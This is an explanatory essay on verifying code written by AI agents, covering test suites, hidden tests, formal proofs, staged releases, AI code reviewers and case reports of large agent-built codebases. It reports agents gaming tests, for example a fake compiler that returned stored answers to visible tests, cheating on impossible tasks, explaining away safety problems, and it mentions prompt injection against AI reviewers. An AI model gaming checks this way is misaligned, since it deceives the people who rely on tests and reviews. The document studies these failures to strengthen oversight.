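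Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs. Suites with higher coverage caught more faults, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was low to moderate. Low coverage is still a useful warning, because a test can't find a fault in code it never runs.

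Inozemtseva and Holmes measured effectiveness with mutation testing, in which a tool makes a small change to the code and runs the tests again. If a test fails, it has caught the changed code, called a "mutant". For example, a tool might change `share + 1` to `share + 2` in the corrected function. The test with 300 still passes because there is no remainder to distribute, which shows that the suite needs a test with a price like 100.

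Mutants are artificial, so they are useful only if tests that catch them also catch real faults. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just et al., 2014) checked this with 357 real faults from five Java programs. Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more of the real faults, regardless of how much code they covered. The common kinds of mutant were good substitutes for 73% of the real faults, but 17% had no good substitute among mutants of any kind.

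Mutation testing takes a lot of computer time but little human time. With one mutant for every ten lines, a million-line program has 100,000 mutants. If the relevant tests take 30 seconds per mutant, the whole run takes 833 hours on one machine, or a little over eight hours on 100 machines. Agents can then write tests to catch the mutants that survive.

However, the score shows only whether the tests detect changes in the code. An agent could catch nearly every mutant by recording the program's current outputs as the expected answers. For example, a test that expects `[33, 33, 33]` records the faulty function's current output.

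A simpler check is to run a new test on the old code, where a test for a bug fix should fail. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code and found that, in most of them, the tests merged with the fix also passed on the unfixed code. Slow code can still return the right answers, so these tests may check that the fix didn't make the answers wrong, but they give no evidence that the code became faster.

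Some tests pass when the program is missing. *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) therefore runs each test suite on an empty version of the program first. If 20 of 100 tests pass with no code and 60 pass with an agent's program, the program is credited with 40 of the other 80, or 50%.

### Changes that pass the tests but aren't fit to merge

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three open-source Python projects review 296 agent-written changes. The changes were written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported on GitHub, and the maintainers didn't know who had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

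That figure already allows for how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the five models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests.

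Some of the rejections concerned style or a project's conventions, which might matter less if only agents maintain the code. In others, the tests had missed that the change didn't solve the problem or broke something else.

The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get feedback and try again. METR says better instructions could probably fix many of the problems. The newest of the five models dates from 2025, so the rejection rate for current models may be quite different.

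In an earlier, much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large repositories. It passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. They estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one had a fault in its core functionality.

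### When agents work towards the tests

In both METR studies, the benchmark's tests were meant to measure the work, not guide it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable a passing result is when agents keep editing the code until the tests pass. Agents built 30 systems, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel, using a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests per system. The researchers then ran hidden tests.

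The visible tests covered features one at a time, while the hidden tests combined them. For example, a visible test for a database might join two tables or group the results, and a hidden test might do both in one query, which the specification also required the database to support.

Nearly all the models did very well on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on how the software organised its attempts. The largest gap in any run was 21 points on systems whose reference version had under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with over 25,000.

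Zhao and colleagues estimate that the gap among the worst tenth of runs grows by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The small systems had about one visible test per 100 lines and the largest about one per 840, so some of the growth may come from having too few tests. The largest reference version had 110,000 lines, which makes the trend a poor basis for predictions about systems with a million lines.

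Deliberate exploits were rare, according to the paper's examination of the programs. Agents much more often built features that worked separately but failed together, which can happen without any intention to game the tests. The paper still calls the whole gap "reward hacking", which suggests cheating.

Even rare exploits can do a lot of harm when software picks the program with the best test score. In one run, an agent wrote a real C compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. It later produced a fake that returned stored answers to the visible tests. The fake scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones, and the software chose it over the real compiler.

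In earlier work by the same team, three models from 2025 tried to speed up code for graphics processors. In 73.8% of cases, the visible score improved but performance in a realistic task did not. The figure for a set of algorithm problems was 46.8%. Many of these cases may be honest attempts at optimisation that didn't carry over to the realistic task. When the models were asked to check their own work for gaming, such cases became less common on the graphics code under some settings, but under one of those settings they became more common on the algorithm problems.

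Training may affect how often models exploit tests. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark by Thaman (2026) in which the rate rose from 0.6% to 13.9% after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) isolates cheating by altering tasks so that no honest solution can pass the tests. Frontier models often passed anyway, and stronger models generally did so more often. Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, but the results are compatible because SpecBench's tasks have honest solutions and stronger models are better at finding them. Together, the results suggest that a stronger model will more often do the real work when it can, but that a passing result from it deserves more suspicion when the task may be impossible or the tests are wrong.

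A team can keep some of its tests hidden from the agents. These tests remain good evidence only while they stay hidden. If the team shows the agents every failure and asks for a fix, the agents gradually learn what the tests check.

Moving harder tests into the visible set has mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap for a database fell from 35 points to 9, but the database had only 11 hidden tests, so the drop amounts to about three tests. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points.

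Hidden tests can also reveal a category of behaviour that nobody tested. Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled nearly all valid programs correctly. Most of its failures were on invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that defines the same variable twice. Its developers had relied on a large test suite of valid programs.

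### Protecting the tests from the agent

Anthropic's training course for Claude users, *Give Claude a feedback loop*, recommends a way to stop an agent from passing a test by editing it. The user adds a test for the bug to the repository before asking for the fix, and an automatic rule then blocks edits to test files while the agent works. This takes little effort, whatever the size of the codebase, but the agent can still write code that works only for the tested inputs.

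Agents may tamper with tests less than people fear. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that agent-assisted pull requests were less likely than human-written ones to modify or delete tests. This is only partly good news, because tests need to change when the program's intended behaviour does. The paper suggests that reviewers check whether a modified test still contains an assertion, the line that compares the result with the expected one.

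Agents write about 90% of the Claude Code team's code. In a November 2026 post for the team about its approach to testing, Osmani writes that agents learn to rerun unreliable tests instead of fixing the code. They run slow tests less often, and then have more trouble finding which edit caused a failure. Osmani also recommends property tests because a tool chooses the inputs, so the agent's assumptions don't determine which cases get tested. When an agent keeps making the same mistake, the team can add an automatic check or a written rule, which Osmani says "(mostly)" stops it from happening again.

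These measures protect the oracle from the agent that wrote the code, but they still rely on somebody choosing good rules. If an agent writes both `split` and its property test, it can choose a rule that is true but useless, such as that every payment is a whole number. People can read the rules in far less time than the code. They should also read the list of approved differences in a differential test, since an agent could hide a bug by adding the resulting difference to that list.

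Some requirements are hard to turn into a test, such as "every part of the shop that charges in instalments uses `split`". Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, proposes having the agent write an evidence file that gives its reasoning and lists the inputs it relied on. The project's automatic checks fail if the file is missing or a listed input has changed, and after a change the agent has to reconsider. The checks can't verify that the reasoning is sound, so Matsakis has other agents re-examine it later. A new payment page that appears in none of the lists could also go unnoticed.

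### Proofs and what they prove

A test covers the inputs it tries, but a proof can cover them all. In formal verification, someone writes a specification in precise mathematical language, and a computer checks a proof that the code satisfies it. For the instalments, a first attempt at a specification might be:

For every total ≥ 0 and every n ≥ 1, `split(total, n)` returns n payments whose sum is total.

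The proof for the corrected function is short. By the definition of division, total = n × share + extra, where extra is at least 0 and less than n. The function returns n payments of share and adds one cent to exactly extra of them. The payments therefore add up to n × share + extra, which equals total.

This rules out the lost cent for every price, including prices that no test would cover. But a function that charges the whole price in the first payment and nothing afterwards also satisfies the specification. Someone has to notice the omission and add that no two payments may differ by more than one cent. A person therefore still has to read the specification, though not the proof, which the computer checks.

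*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a study of security software that agents wrote and proved in the language Ada/SPARK, describes errors that valid proofs missed because nobody had specified the property that mattered. One encoder passed its proof although it was correct for only one of its possible settings. A function that derives encryption keys had values in the wrong order and still passed every check.

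Proving software correct used to take too much work for nearly all projects. The best-known early success was the verification of seL4, a small operating system kernel (Klein and colleagues, 2009). The table compares that proof with one for xv6, a teaching operating system, from *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026).

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
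| Lines of code | 8,700 | 6,657 |
| Lines of proof | about 200,000 | about 1.6 million |
| Effort | about 20 person-years | 102 days |
| Who wrote the proof | People | AI agents, with detailed human direction |

The two projects proved different things, so the table doesn't measure exactly how much agents speed up the work, but agents have greatly reduced the effort required. The xv6 proof is also unusually detailed, covering the bytes that the processor runs and events such as power failures. It uncovered 11 bugs in a system that people had written without verification in mind. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to inspect the 1.6 million lines of proof, but they had to design the overall approach, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

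Their main theorem describes what may appear on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, for example, the only allowed responses are "hello world" and certain error messages. Much of the kernel has to work for this to be true. But the theorem doesn't require the system to respond, so a system that printed nothing would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 and type the command to check that it responds. The proof also doesn't rule out one program learning another's secrets.

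A full specification can take nearly as long to read as the code. The main specification of seL4 has about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the C code it describes. At that ratio, a million lines of code would need about 560,000 lines of specification. Reading them would take 1,400 hours at 400 lines an hour, and mathematical definitions probably take longer. A shorter specification takes less time to read but leaves more behaviour unspecified. It can still be a good choice if it covers the few properties that matter most, such as never charging a customer twice.

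Agents can now write some verified programs from scratch. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents specifications for 43 small repositories, averaging 17 functions and 63 specifications each, and asked them to write the code and the proofs. The best agent completed 27 repositories. The agents had the most trouble with rules that involve several parts of a program, and such rules are common in large codebases.

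Even careful people make mistakes in specifications. Ye and colleagues reviewed every specification by hand, and also let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. These proofs exposed several errors that the reviewers had missed. Such proofs can't expose a specification that is satisfiable but too weak, like the first one for `split`.

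Agents are not yet a reliable source of specifications either. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an agent fixing real reported problems solved 85.0% without a supplied specification and between 94.0% and 96.2% with a correct one, depending on the proof language. Having the agent write the specification itself and prove its code against it didn't help. An agent that misunderstands a problem can write the misunderstanding into the specification and then prove that its code matches.

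### Staged release and production data

Real users try combinations that no tester thought of, so a team can learn more from a staged release, in which the new version at first handles a small share of requests, perhaps 1%, and the old version handles the rest. Monitoring software compares the crashes, error rates and response times of the two versions. The team raises the new version's share in steps as long as it does no worse than the old one. Otherwise the team rolls back, sending all requests to the old version again.

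Each stage has to last long enough to show a difference. Suppose the shop handles ten million requests a day, of which 0.1% normally fail, and the new version doubles that rate. If the new version gets 1% of requests, it handles about 4,200 in an hour and fails on about eight instead of four, a difference that could easily be chance. In a day it handles 100,000 and fails on about 200 instead of 100, which is very unlikely to be chance.

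A rare fault can escape even a full day at this stage. If a fault strikes one request in a million, the chance that it appears at least once in 100,000 requests is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

So there is about a 90% chance that the trial won't trigger the fault. After the full release, the fault will affect about ten customers a day. The shop would need about three million trial requests for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, and someone would still have to notice one unusual failure among thousands of ordinary ones. The same limit applies to random tests before release, although a team can aim those at cases it considers risky.

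Rolling back also can't undo everything. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers all at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, and many could not start up properly to receive the correction. CrowdStrike then promised to release such updates in stages. If the shop went back to its old version, that would stop new mistakes but would not refund the customers it had already overcharged.

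Production records can show whether quality holds up as agents write more code. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that the number of changes the Claude Code team merged more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted about 20% more changes in total, so users could have encountered more faults even though the average change was safer.

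Monitoring works best for faults that cause visible errors. The first version of `split` never crashes, so a staged release would show no errors even while the shop lost a cent or more on many orders. The shop could check live orders against the rule from its property test and raise an alarm whenever the payments don't add up to the price.

An agent trying to reduce the error count could make the records less informative, for example by writing code that catches an error and returns a plausible answer. The team can guard against this by using records that the program doesn't produce. The shop, for instance, can compare its bank's figures for payments received with the prices of the items it has shipped.

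## AI models as reviewers

An AI reviewer is a language model, or a group of them, that examines a change and reports problems. It can find kinds of mistakes that no static analysis rule covers, and it can find a fault without triggering it, as a test must. It is much faster than a person, but that helps only if it finds a good share of the bugs, including those missed by the agent that wrote the code.

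### How a current system works

In March 2026 Anthropic released a code review system that it was already using on nearly all its own pull requests. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, several agents search a change for bugs in parallel. Large changes get more agents. Agents then check each suspected bug to remove false alarms, and the system ranks the rest by severity. It posts a summary on the pull request and comments on the affected lines, but a person still decides whether to approve the change. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25.

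In the shop example, a searching agent might notice that the new bulk price update doesn't clear the cache, although the older update function does. A checking agent would then determine whether a customer could still see the old price. If other code emptied the cache after every bulk update, the checking agent would discard the finding.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company began using an AI review system. The system found problems in 31% of pull requests with fewer than 50 changed lines and in 84% of those with more than 1,000, where it found an average of 7.5 each. Engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as wrong.

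The last figure measures precision, the share of findings that are real bugs. Suppose a reviewer makes 200 findings and 199 are real bugs. Its precision is 99.5% regardless of how many bugs the code contains, but it has found about 80% of them if there are 250 and about 40% if there are 500. Anthropic's figures can't show recall, the share of bugs found, because nobody knows how many bugs the pull requests contained. Even the precision may be overstated, since an engineer who ignores a false alarm without marking it leaves no record.

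An AI reviewer can make mostly useful comments and still miss most bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 changes to Python projects, each of which had introduced a known bug. Language models judged 78% of the comments by Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, to be useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the bugs.

### How many known bugs AI reviewers find

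The best systems that Pereira and colleagues tested found about a third of the bugs, using models that are now well out of date. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 bugs from 98 popular GitHub projects. People caught half of these bugs during review and half after the merge. The researchers used the SZZ algorithm to trace the bugs caught after the merge back to the changes that introduced them, and a language model to remove doubtful matches.

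Each AI reviewer could explore the project as it stood at the time, but was not told that the change contained a bug. It succeeded if one of its top five findings identified the bug.

| Model | Bugs people caught in review | Bugs people found after the merge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |

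About five months separate the two Claude models, so recall is rising quickly. The last column is more impressive because those bugs had got past whatever review the projects did. But the benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has noticed, and AI reviewers may find those harder.

Yang, He and colleagues also report that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure doesn't measure how well people review, because the researchers chose half of the bugs from ones that people had caught. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the other half.

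AI reviewers did worse on large changes, as people do. They also found up to 25.5% fewer bugs in two private repositories, which averaged more than 100,000 source files, than in GitHub projects. Repository size may not be the cause, since the number of lines in a GitHub project had no clear effect after adjusting for the size of the change. Another possible explanation is that only 23% of the bugs in the private repositories were visible in the diff, compared with 46% on GitHub. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible. The stale price in the shop's cache isn't visible in either diff.

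The reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and ran code in 8% of their steps.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into Firefox, OpenSSL and seven other systems. Recall, the share of vulnerabilities caught, ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6. In 68% of the misses, the model flagged a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. Recall across all the models fell from 69.6% when the cause lay in one file to 38.5% when it involved five or more.

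### What the findings cost to check

An Opus 5 review in CRBugBench cost $2.97 on average and produced about six findings. The median change had 189 lines, so a million lines would be about 5,300 changes of that size. Reviewing them all would cost about $16,000 at that rate, or $80,000 to $130,000 at Anthropic's average price for its own review system.

The reviews would also produce about 33,000 findings. At five minutes each, checking them would take a person about 2,800 hours, more than the 2,500 hours needed to read the code. Checking only the top finding for each change would take about 440 hours, but it would catch 36% instead of 64% of the kind of bugs people found after the merge. The real number of findings may be lower, because every change in the benchmark contained a known bug.

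A review with no findings is good evidence that a change doesn't contain the kind of flaw tested. Yang, Yang and colleagues also had the models review a repaired version of each change. Claude Opus 5.5 reported no findings for about 2% of the flawed changes and 15% of the repaired ones. At those rates, if 5% of a team's changes had such flaws, a change with no findings would have less than a 1% chance of being flawed. But few changes would pass this way, because most of the repaired ones still received comments. The researchers didn't check whether those comments identified other real problems.

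### When the author's explanation misleads the reviewer

In one CRBugBench task, the code did not do what a code comment and the pull request's description said it should, but every model accepted it. Agents routinely write confident descriptions of their own changes, so they could often mislead reviewers this way without intending to. Yang, Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which persuasive wording biased AI security reviews.

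An author can also hide instructions to the AI reviewer in comments or other text in the code. This attack, called prompt injection, has no complete defence. A team could have one AI reviewer examine the code without its comments or description, though that reviewer would have less information about the purpose of the change.

### The case for ending human review

Martin Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues in *The End of Code Review* that compulsory human review is no longer necessary. He thinks agents can find defects, enforce style and explain code more cheaply than people can. He also calls human review of everything agents write a dead end, because people can't keep up and will approve code that looks right and passes its tests.

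Monperrus proposes that a separate agent review each change and involve a person only if the agent is uncertain or the change is risky. People would still make major architectural decisions and approve code for which a named person must take legal responsibility.

His criticism of human review has more support than his case for agents. Approvals without comments have become more common, and human reviewers in experiments missed many planted defects. But he reports no new experiment, and much of his evidence concerns older review models or agents' ability to fix bugs, which is a different task from reviewing code. He also calls agents' reviews instantaneous and deterministic, but Opus 5 took almost ten minutes on average in CRBugBench, and agents can give different answers when they repeat a review.

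The central disagreement is over whether people still catch enough of what agents miss to justify the time. Opus 5 missed about 20% of the bugs that human reviewers caught. People were also better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, although agents were better at finding severe bugs. But many of those human reviewers knew their projects. A human reviewer may not have that knowledge of a codebase that agents wrote from the start, so Monperrus's argument is stronger there. Without human review, the team would still lose the chance to learn the system by reviewing it, and an agent's explanation would help only if somebody read it.

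### Does AI-only review cause people to abandon changes?

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, by Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, seems to provide evidence against Monperrus. Of the 3,109 agent pull requests in the study, projects merged a smaller share of those with comments only from AI reviewers than of those with comments only from people. Projects closed 35% of the 281 AI-only pull requests without merging them, compared with 22% of the 1,176 human-only ones.

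To explain the difference, they searched the AI reviewers' comments for words about important problems, such as crashes and security holes. In 60% of the 98 closed AI-only pull requests, at most 30% of the comments contained such words. They conclude that noisy comments contributed to pull requests being abandoned.

The study doesn't establish this, because it didn't measure the comments on AI-only pull requests that projects merged, and those comments may have been equally noisy. Causation could also run the other way, since a maintainer who wants a change is likely to comment on it. The AI-only group therefore probably contains many changes that nobody wanted.

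Chowdhury and colleagues also didn't adjust for the project, the size of the change or the agent that wrote it, although projects merge Codex's changes almost twice as often as Copilot's. In 36 of the 98 closed pull requests, GitHub's security scanner was counted as the reviewer. Closing a pull request is also the right decision when the change is bad, whoever reviewed it. Chowdhury and colleagues warn that correlation doesn't imply causation.

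A better test would randomly assign pull requests to AI-only or human review and count the bugs that appeared later. Yang, He and colleagues cite a controlled study of how AI reviews affect human reviewers. Expert developers who received AI reviews found more of the minor problems but not more of the serious ones, and they didn't finish sooner.

### When two reviewers miss the same bugs

Monperrus's answer to missed bugs is to use several AI reviewers, possibly based on different models. The benefit depends on how often they miss the same bugs. For two reviewers, A and B:

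P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If two AI reviewers, A and B, each miss 30% of bugs and their misses are independent, 30% × 30% = 9% of bugs get past both. But if B misses 70% of the bugs that A misses, 30% × 70% = 21% get past both. Adding B then catches 30% of the bugs that A misses, instead of 70%.

Reviewers can miss the same bugs even if they have no training in common, because some bugs are hard for all of them. Suppose half the bugs are easy and half are hard, and two reviewers working independently each miss 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each misses 30% of the bugs overall, and 13% are missed by both. If every bug were equally hard, with the same 30% miss rate, both would miss only 9%.

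Yang, Yang and colleagues provide good evidence that models from different families miss the same vulnerabilities. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and GLM 5.3 come from different companies, and each missed 22% to 25% of the 265 vulnerabilities. All three missed the same 27, compared with the three or four expected if their misses were independent. All eight models missed the same 23, compared with an expected number below one. The researchers can't tell whether the overlap was due to shared training, hard vulnerabilities or errors in the grading.

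Adding a review by an older model from the same family helped very little. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also a weaker model, found only four of the 63 vulnerabilities that GPT-6 Sol missed. Using the same model in a different way helped more. On 260 of the changes, Anthropic's security review software, running Opus 5.5, found 31 vulnerabilities that an ordinary Opus 5.5 review had missed, but missed 11 that the ordinary review had found. The software also produced more than three times as many findings as the ordinary review and cost about ten times as much.

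It is unclear whether combining reviews from different models is worth the extra effort. In CRBugBench, three combined reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol found 53.6% of post-merge bugs, while three by different models found 52.8%. Two of those three models came from OpenAI, so the mixture wasn't very diverse. A single GPT-5.6 Sol reviewer told to be more thorough found 54.0% at about a quarter of the cost.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) offers some support for using different models as reviewers. Of all the distinct findings in a pair of reviews, 52.2% appeared in both when the same model wrote them, compared with 37% to 46% when different models did. But some of the extra findings could be false alarms, so less overlap doesn't necessarily mean fewer missed bugs.

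The developer paddo had other companies' models review changes that Claude had already reviewed. Of 51 such reviews, 29 found a serious bug, although about one in four findings was wrong. This is one developer's anecdote, and one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29. Some code also changed between the two reviews. Claude did not review the changes a second time for comparison, so some of the benefit may have come from a second review rather than from a different model.

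For an agent-written codebase, mistakes shared by the writer and the reviewer matter most. If an agent writes code that loses a cent by rounding instalments down, a reviewer based on the same model may make the same mistake and approve it. The benchmarks don't measure shared mistakes well, because people wrote much of the code in them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes an experiment by Mi and colleagues in which a second agent accepted the first agent's errors in chip design code. But the paper found no study that directly measured the errors shared by a model that writes code and a model that reviews it.

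This gap in the evidence matters because the same product often writes and reviews a change, as Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found. The Claude Code team also uses Claude to both write and review code.

### Agents that leave the checking to others

Groups of agents can also miss a problem because each agent keeps to its own task. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had agents build software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They told the agents that the software must catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Catching 95% of the test cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so no program could do both, and the agents had to choose between the two requirements.

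Software built by a team of nine agents running Claude Mythos Preview caught a far smaller share of sepsis cases than software built by one agent running the same model, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five or less for two other models.

In the teams, a manager divided the work among eight coders. Team members were less likely than an agent working alone to test the whole system for safety problems, and more likely to ignore or explain away the problems they found. Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, let it edit any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

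The experiment used only Anthropic's models, and the gap varied by task. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on one task and the smallest on another. The experiment also measured how agents balanced conflicting goals, not how many bugs they found. Still, the results give a team reason to make at least one AI reviewer responsible for the whole program, instead of having every reviewer check a separate change.

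### More findings than people can handle

AI reviewers can also find bugs faster than people can check and repair them. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used Claude models to look for vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results for open-source projects:

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Models reported a possible vulnerability | 37,966 |
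| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of individual findings. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), it lists 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. The 217 are among the 629 that maintainers have fixed, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). The share of reported vulnerabilities with a fix is therefore about 4% counting only the 217, or 12% counting all 629.

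Many of the reports are recent and fixes take time, but the backlog is growing quickly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that in the eight weeks to 2 November, total findings rose by 11,813 and the number marked as fixed rose by 15. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, calls the results a "staggering failure", which is too harsh if fixes are only delayed. The ledger behind these counts also missed many fixes.

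People have to check the problems an AI model reports before anyone can fix them. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that people had reviewed about 6,000 of 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in six months. At that pace, the other 23,000 would take almost two years.

Security firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid, but that figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic also sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without this independent check. Maintainers may judge findings differently from security firms. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic. He concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, according to Poireault.

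Agents can write fixes too, but these also need checking. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex vulnerabilities under various conditions. The models seldom blocked every known route of attack while preserving the program's behavior. Some of their fixes passed the tests without removing the underlying fault. Six difficult cases don't show how well agents repair ordinary bugs, but the results are a reason not to treat a vulnerability as closed just because an agent has submitted a fix.

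A company that owns an agent-written codebase can assign agents to every finding, whereas Anthropic has to wait for volunteers. But each fix is another change to review. If AI reviewers found 300 real bugs a week and the company could safely repair 200, it would have 5,200 known bugs still unrepaired after a year.

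## Case reports of four large agent-written codebases

Most studies test one oversight signal at a time, but a team whose agents write its software has to use several together. Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of four projects in which agents wrote all or nearly all of the code. The accounts include details that experiments leave out, such as how agents got around a check and how the team responded. They are weaker evidence about how good the code was, because the people who wrote them had worked on the projects and were employed by companies that sell coding agents.

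### A C compiler tested against GCC

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a February 2026 project at Anthropic in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line C compiler over two weeks. The model fees were just under $20,000, or about 20 cents a line. A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour and is paid $80 an hour also costs 20 cents a line, so having a person read the compiler once would have cost about as much as having agents write it.

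Carlini set the goal and some of the design, then let the agents choose their own tasks and merge their own work. He put most of his effort into the tests, because an agent will solve the wrong problem if doing so passes the tests. A compiler suits this approach unusually well because public test suites already exist and GCC can serve as the test oracle.

The agents could share out the small tests, but compiling Linux was one huge task, so all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then had GCC compile most of Linux's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If the resulting system worked, the new compiler had handled its share correctly. If it didn't, the test software moved some of those files back to GCC and tried again to narrow down the fault. This let the agents work on different files at once. Some faults appeared only when the new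 compiler handled two particular files together, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

The finished compiler could build Linux for three processor families and passed 99% of the tests in most test suites. It also had limits that a pass rate doesn't show. Programs it compiled ran slower than programs compiled by GCC with every optimisation turned off. On ordinary PC processors, Linux needs start-up code that fits in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced a version larger than 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC to compile that code instead. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added stricter automatic checks, but he could not remove all the limits.

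SpecBench's hidden tests later showed that the compiler also accepted many invalid programs. The version tested had 186,000 lines, perhaps because Carlini kept the agents working on it after he published. He used to test companies' security for a living, and the project left him uneasy about software that no programmer has checked. He writes that with autonomous agents, "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done".

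### OpenAI's product, where human review was optional

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product that had no existing program to copy. The team started with an empty repository in August 2025 and had a rule that people would write none of the code. Five months later, agents had produced about a million lines, including tests, tools and documentation, in roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product, and some people outside the company were testing it.

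Three engineers directed most of this work, and the team later grew to seven. At 400 lines an hour, three people working full-time would have needed about 21 weeks to read a million lines, nearly the whole five months. The average pull request added about 670 lines, whereas the median change at Google modified 24.

Human review before merging was optional. Agents reviewed their own and each other's pull requests until every agent reviewer approved, and often merged them too. Few checks could block a merge, and when a test failed intermittently, the team often just reran it. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce code this fast, corrections take little effort and waiting holds up a lot of work, but that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team with low output. The potential harm also matters, since a bug in the shop's payment code takes money from customers, whereas one in an internal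 tool annoys colleagues.

The team relied heavily on rules about structure. Each part of the product has the same layers in a fixed order, from data types to the user interface, and automatic checks reject code that uses a layer it shouldn't. In the shop, such a rule could stop the checkout page from reading prices directly from the database. Other rules limit file size or require a standard log format, and the error messages include instructions for fixing the problem. These checks work as well on a million lines as on a thousand, but a cache that returns the wrong price could pass all of them. Agents also wrote the checks, so someone should make sure the checks reject bad code.

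Agents also copied poor patterns already in the repository. The engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop", and they couldn't keep up. They then wrote down principles, such as using shared helper functions instead of writing new ones. Agents now regularly look for violations and open small pull requests to correct them. Lopopolo says a person can review most of these in under a minute. At 400 lines an hour, a person reads about seven lines in a minute, so either the corrections are tiny or people only skim them.

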